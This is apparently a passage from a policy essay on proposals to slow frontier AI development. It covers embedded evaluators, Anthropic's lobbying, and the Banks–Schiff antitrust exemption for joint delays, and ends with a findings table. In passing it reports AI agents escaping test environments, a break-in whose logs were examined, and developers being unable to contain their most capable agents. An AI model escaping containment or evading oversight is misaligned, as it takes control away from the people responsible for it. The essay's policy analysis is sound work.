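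Meanwhile Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting technical progress, so these releases don't contradict him. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another. An embedded evaluator could say how much those models would have earned and whether they were ready to sell.

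Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the essay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining the MSCI indexes, so we can't tell how much the essay contributed. Investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster. But Anthropic can point to an earlier sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its several-month lead.

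The strongest evidence against Anthropic is the draft bill from October, which would have overridden some state laws and allowed only a judge to suspend a model. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Zvi quotes this passage and strongly agrees with it. Amodei may have listened to critics of the leaked draft, or his lobbyists may still prefer the draft's terms. The provisions they now ask congressional staff to add or remove will be better evidence than either document.

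Amodei very probably believes in the danger, since he was discussing it long before he had a company to protect. His company's recent conduct makes it more likely than not that the danger is also a main reason for his proposals, though the company has not shown that it would accept strong rules when they threatened its business. The evidence for Altman's sincerity is weaker. He said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI paused some of its work, but it has also spent years resisting particular rules. Musk wrote only three words, which did not commit him to anything and are almost no evidence of his motives.

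### Embedded evaluators and the charge of weakness

Evaluators working inside a company could check many claims that outsiders can't, including when training started. Karpf doubts they would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. If they earn as much, the money may come from funders with a stake in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while depending on it for fees.

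He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, is "not meaningfully independent" and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges understates METR's independence, since METR contradicted OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, because METR could study the logs of the break-in only on OpenAI's terms.

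The share listing makes the funding problem worse, because employees who donate to evaluators will have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise. Legislators can address this with little burden on honest companies by requiring all developers to pay into a common fund, having a public body assign the evaluators, and barring evaluators from owning shares in the companies or joining them for two years after an evaluation.

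Zvi reports that the companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. That is a better reason to restrict a nonprofit, whose staff could leave for a competitor, than to restrict a regulator bound by confidentiality.

Even good evaluators can only report what they find. Zvi worries that Amodei's risk assessments and audits lack "teeth". He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy, and he expects less careful companies to treat new paperwork even more cynically. Letting the government block a model would help, provided the law defined unacceptable risk and let the regulator act before harm occurred.

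Representative Casar, who wants a ban, considers any slowdown inadequate. "Blog posts are nice," he wrote on the night of the second essay. "Laws are better." Amodei believes that careful developers can build advanced AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise but, as Zvi points out, doesn't explain how the company would find out in time. A legislator who finds Amodei's optimism unconvincing has a good reason to want stricter rules, but no reason to reject evaluators or testing in the meantime. The plan's weakness doesn't prove that the urgency is a pretext, because people who believe in a danger often disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

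### Why the companies want an antitrust exemption

Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3 and an all-out race at 1. If one races while the other slows down, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down.

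They could escape by making an agreement and letting evaluators check that both keep it. But two companies that want to charge high prices face the same kind of dilemma, because each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law forbids them to agree on prices, because their customers would pay more. An agreement to delay new models might reduce the danger while also saving the companies money and leaving customers with worse products.

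Current law already lets a developer slow down alone, as Sacks told the companies to do. It also lets competitors lobby together for a law that would slow them all, under a doctrine the Supreme Court established in 1961. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which announces a proposed exemption, acknowledges that companies may already share information about cyber threats.

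Agreements to limit development are riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Safety may be a poor defence in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Even a lawful agreement may seem too risky to sign, because anyone who wins an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. An article in Lawfare argues that the fear of being sued can be enough to deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

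So there is a real legal obstacle, and the companies did not make it up in September to get an exemption. Felstead described it in November 2025, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, well before the summer's break-ins.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. One of its two exemptions would let companies share information or assistance about serious AI risks, such as theft by a foreign adversary, help with weapons, or loss of human control. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks.

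The senators' press release presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. That explains why companies should share information about thieves, but not very well why competitors should be allowed to postpone products together. The senators didn't hide this second exemption, since the release mentions "other serious national security threats" and the bill defines them openly, but a voter who read only the headline would not have known about it.

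The bill has some safeguards. Before a joint delay, the companies must describe the risk and the proposed limits to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. If sued, they must prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The attorney general can also sue to stop an agreement that would probably increase the risk overall.

Several clauses are still broader than the danger requires.

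| The bill as introduced | What could go wrong | Narrower clause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must give notice of a joint delay | They can begin at once, without approval | The delay needs approval, except for a short emergency halt |
| The notices stay secret | Customers and competitors may not know of the agreement | The government publishes the parties, purpose and length, but no dangerous details |
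| An explicit bar on price-fixing and boycotts covers only information sharing | Companies may claim more freedom when they agree on a delay | The bar covers both exemptions |
| A joint limit may apply to any AI | Companies might agree to keep a competitor's model off their services | Companies may limit only their own models |
| The exemption has no end date | It outlasts the emergency | It lapses after two years unless Congress renews it |

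The "exclusive purpose" clause makes judges decide why a developer acted, the question that has caused so much trouble throughout this dispute. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial" part of an action to serve another purpose, which is stricter than asking which purpose predominates. A developer that fears its next model but would also like to save a billion dollars on training might fail the test. Honest companies would then get little protection, but if judges read the clause more generously, dishonest companies could use it too. Judges could more easily assess what an agreement does, such as whether it covers only models that failed a stated test and ends when they pass.

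An earlier House version was better in some respects. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, would also have required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission, the other main antitrust enforcer. Either agency could have withdrawn the protection if it found that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The Senate bill involves only the Justice Department and has no equivalent clause about anticompetitive acts.

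Schiff and Banks also submitted an amendment to the 2027 defence authorisation bill, according to the Congressional Record. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress has to pass that legislation every year, so members can rarely reject it because of one clause. Legislators of all parties use it to pass unrelated measures, which doesn't prove bad faith. But this route gives the public less chance to examine an exemption that would keep companies' agreements secret. By the end of November, Congress had enacted no exemption.

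### Is the exemption a ruse?

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), a Washington Monthly article by Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure talks about safety.

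They have a point about necessity. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, the companies would not need to agree on a wait among themselves. A law would also be enforceable in court and would bind developers that refused to join an agreement. Amodei argued in September that companies should coordinate because "passing laws can take time". But Congress would also have to pass a law to grant the exemption. The exemption might pass sooner because it is shorter and asks less of the companies, but asking less of them is hardly an advantage.

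"Ruse" is a charge about motive, however, and the evidence for it is weak. In November, Amodei asked for a government-imposed wait. A company that mainly wanted to collude would have little reason to ask for one, since it would make collusion unnecessary. None of the five principles in his second essay is an antitrust exemption. His request doesn't clear the other companies, which have made none as detailed.

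Legislators could test all of them by offering the statutory wait and the exemption for sharing information, but not the exemption for joint delays. A company worried about safety would get nearly everything it needs. If it still pressed for private agreements, Hanley and Rao's suspicion would look much better founded. The company would then have to name a delay that the law couldn't impose and that competitors should be free to arrange in secret.

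The case for an antitrust exemption is stronger for sharing information than for joint delays. When one developer discovers that its agents can escape from a certain kind of test environment, its competitors need to know within days, and telling them doesn't harm customers. Congress could exempt such sharing for two years while still barring companies from exchanging prices. It could refuse to exempt joint delays, or allow only a brief emergency halt that the Justice Department approves and announces.

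### Findings

The confidence levels below are judgments about the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Check | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present danger | Developers can't reliably contain their most capable agents | High | A year of independent monitoring without a serious escape |
| Future danger | Models may soon do most of the work of building their successors, with serious risks | Low to moderate | Outside measurements of how much research models do without people |
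| Race with China | The lead leaves room for a wait of a few months, but not for a slowdown of a year or more by American developers alone | Moderate | A better estimate of the lead, or an agreement with China that both sides can verify |
| Gain | Anthropic would gain from a slowdown that preserved its position, but strong blocking powers could cost it a great deal | Moderate | Private requests to weaken the blocking powers |
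| Amodei's sincerity | He believes in the danger, and it is probably a main reason for his proposals | High on belief, moderate on reason | Anthropic opposes a bill that carries out his five principles |
| Altman's sincerity | He probably takes the danger seriously, but his reasons for supporting a slowdown are unclear | Low | OpenAI supports or opposes a binding wait |
| Musk's sincerity | His endorsement shows very little | High | xAI admits evaluators or delays a model at real cost |
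| Exemption for sharing risk information | Justified, with an end date | Moderate | Proof that current law already protects such sharing, or evidence that companies misuse it |
| Exemption for joint delays | Not justified as drafted, because a statutory wait would do more with less secrecy | Moderate to high | A specific danger that only a private agreement could address in time |
| Override of state laws in Anthropic's October draft | Not justified | High | A federal law at least as strict, with an end date for the override |
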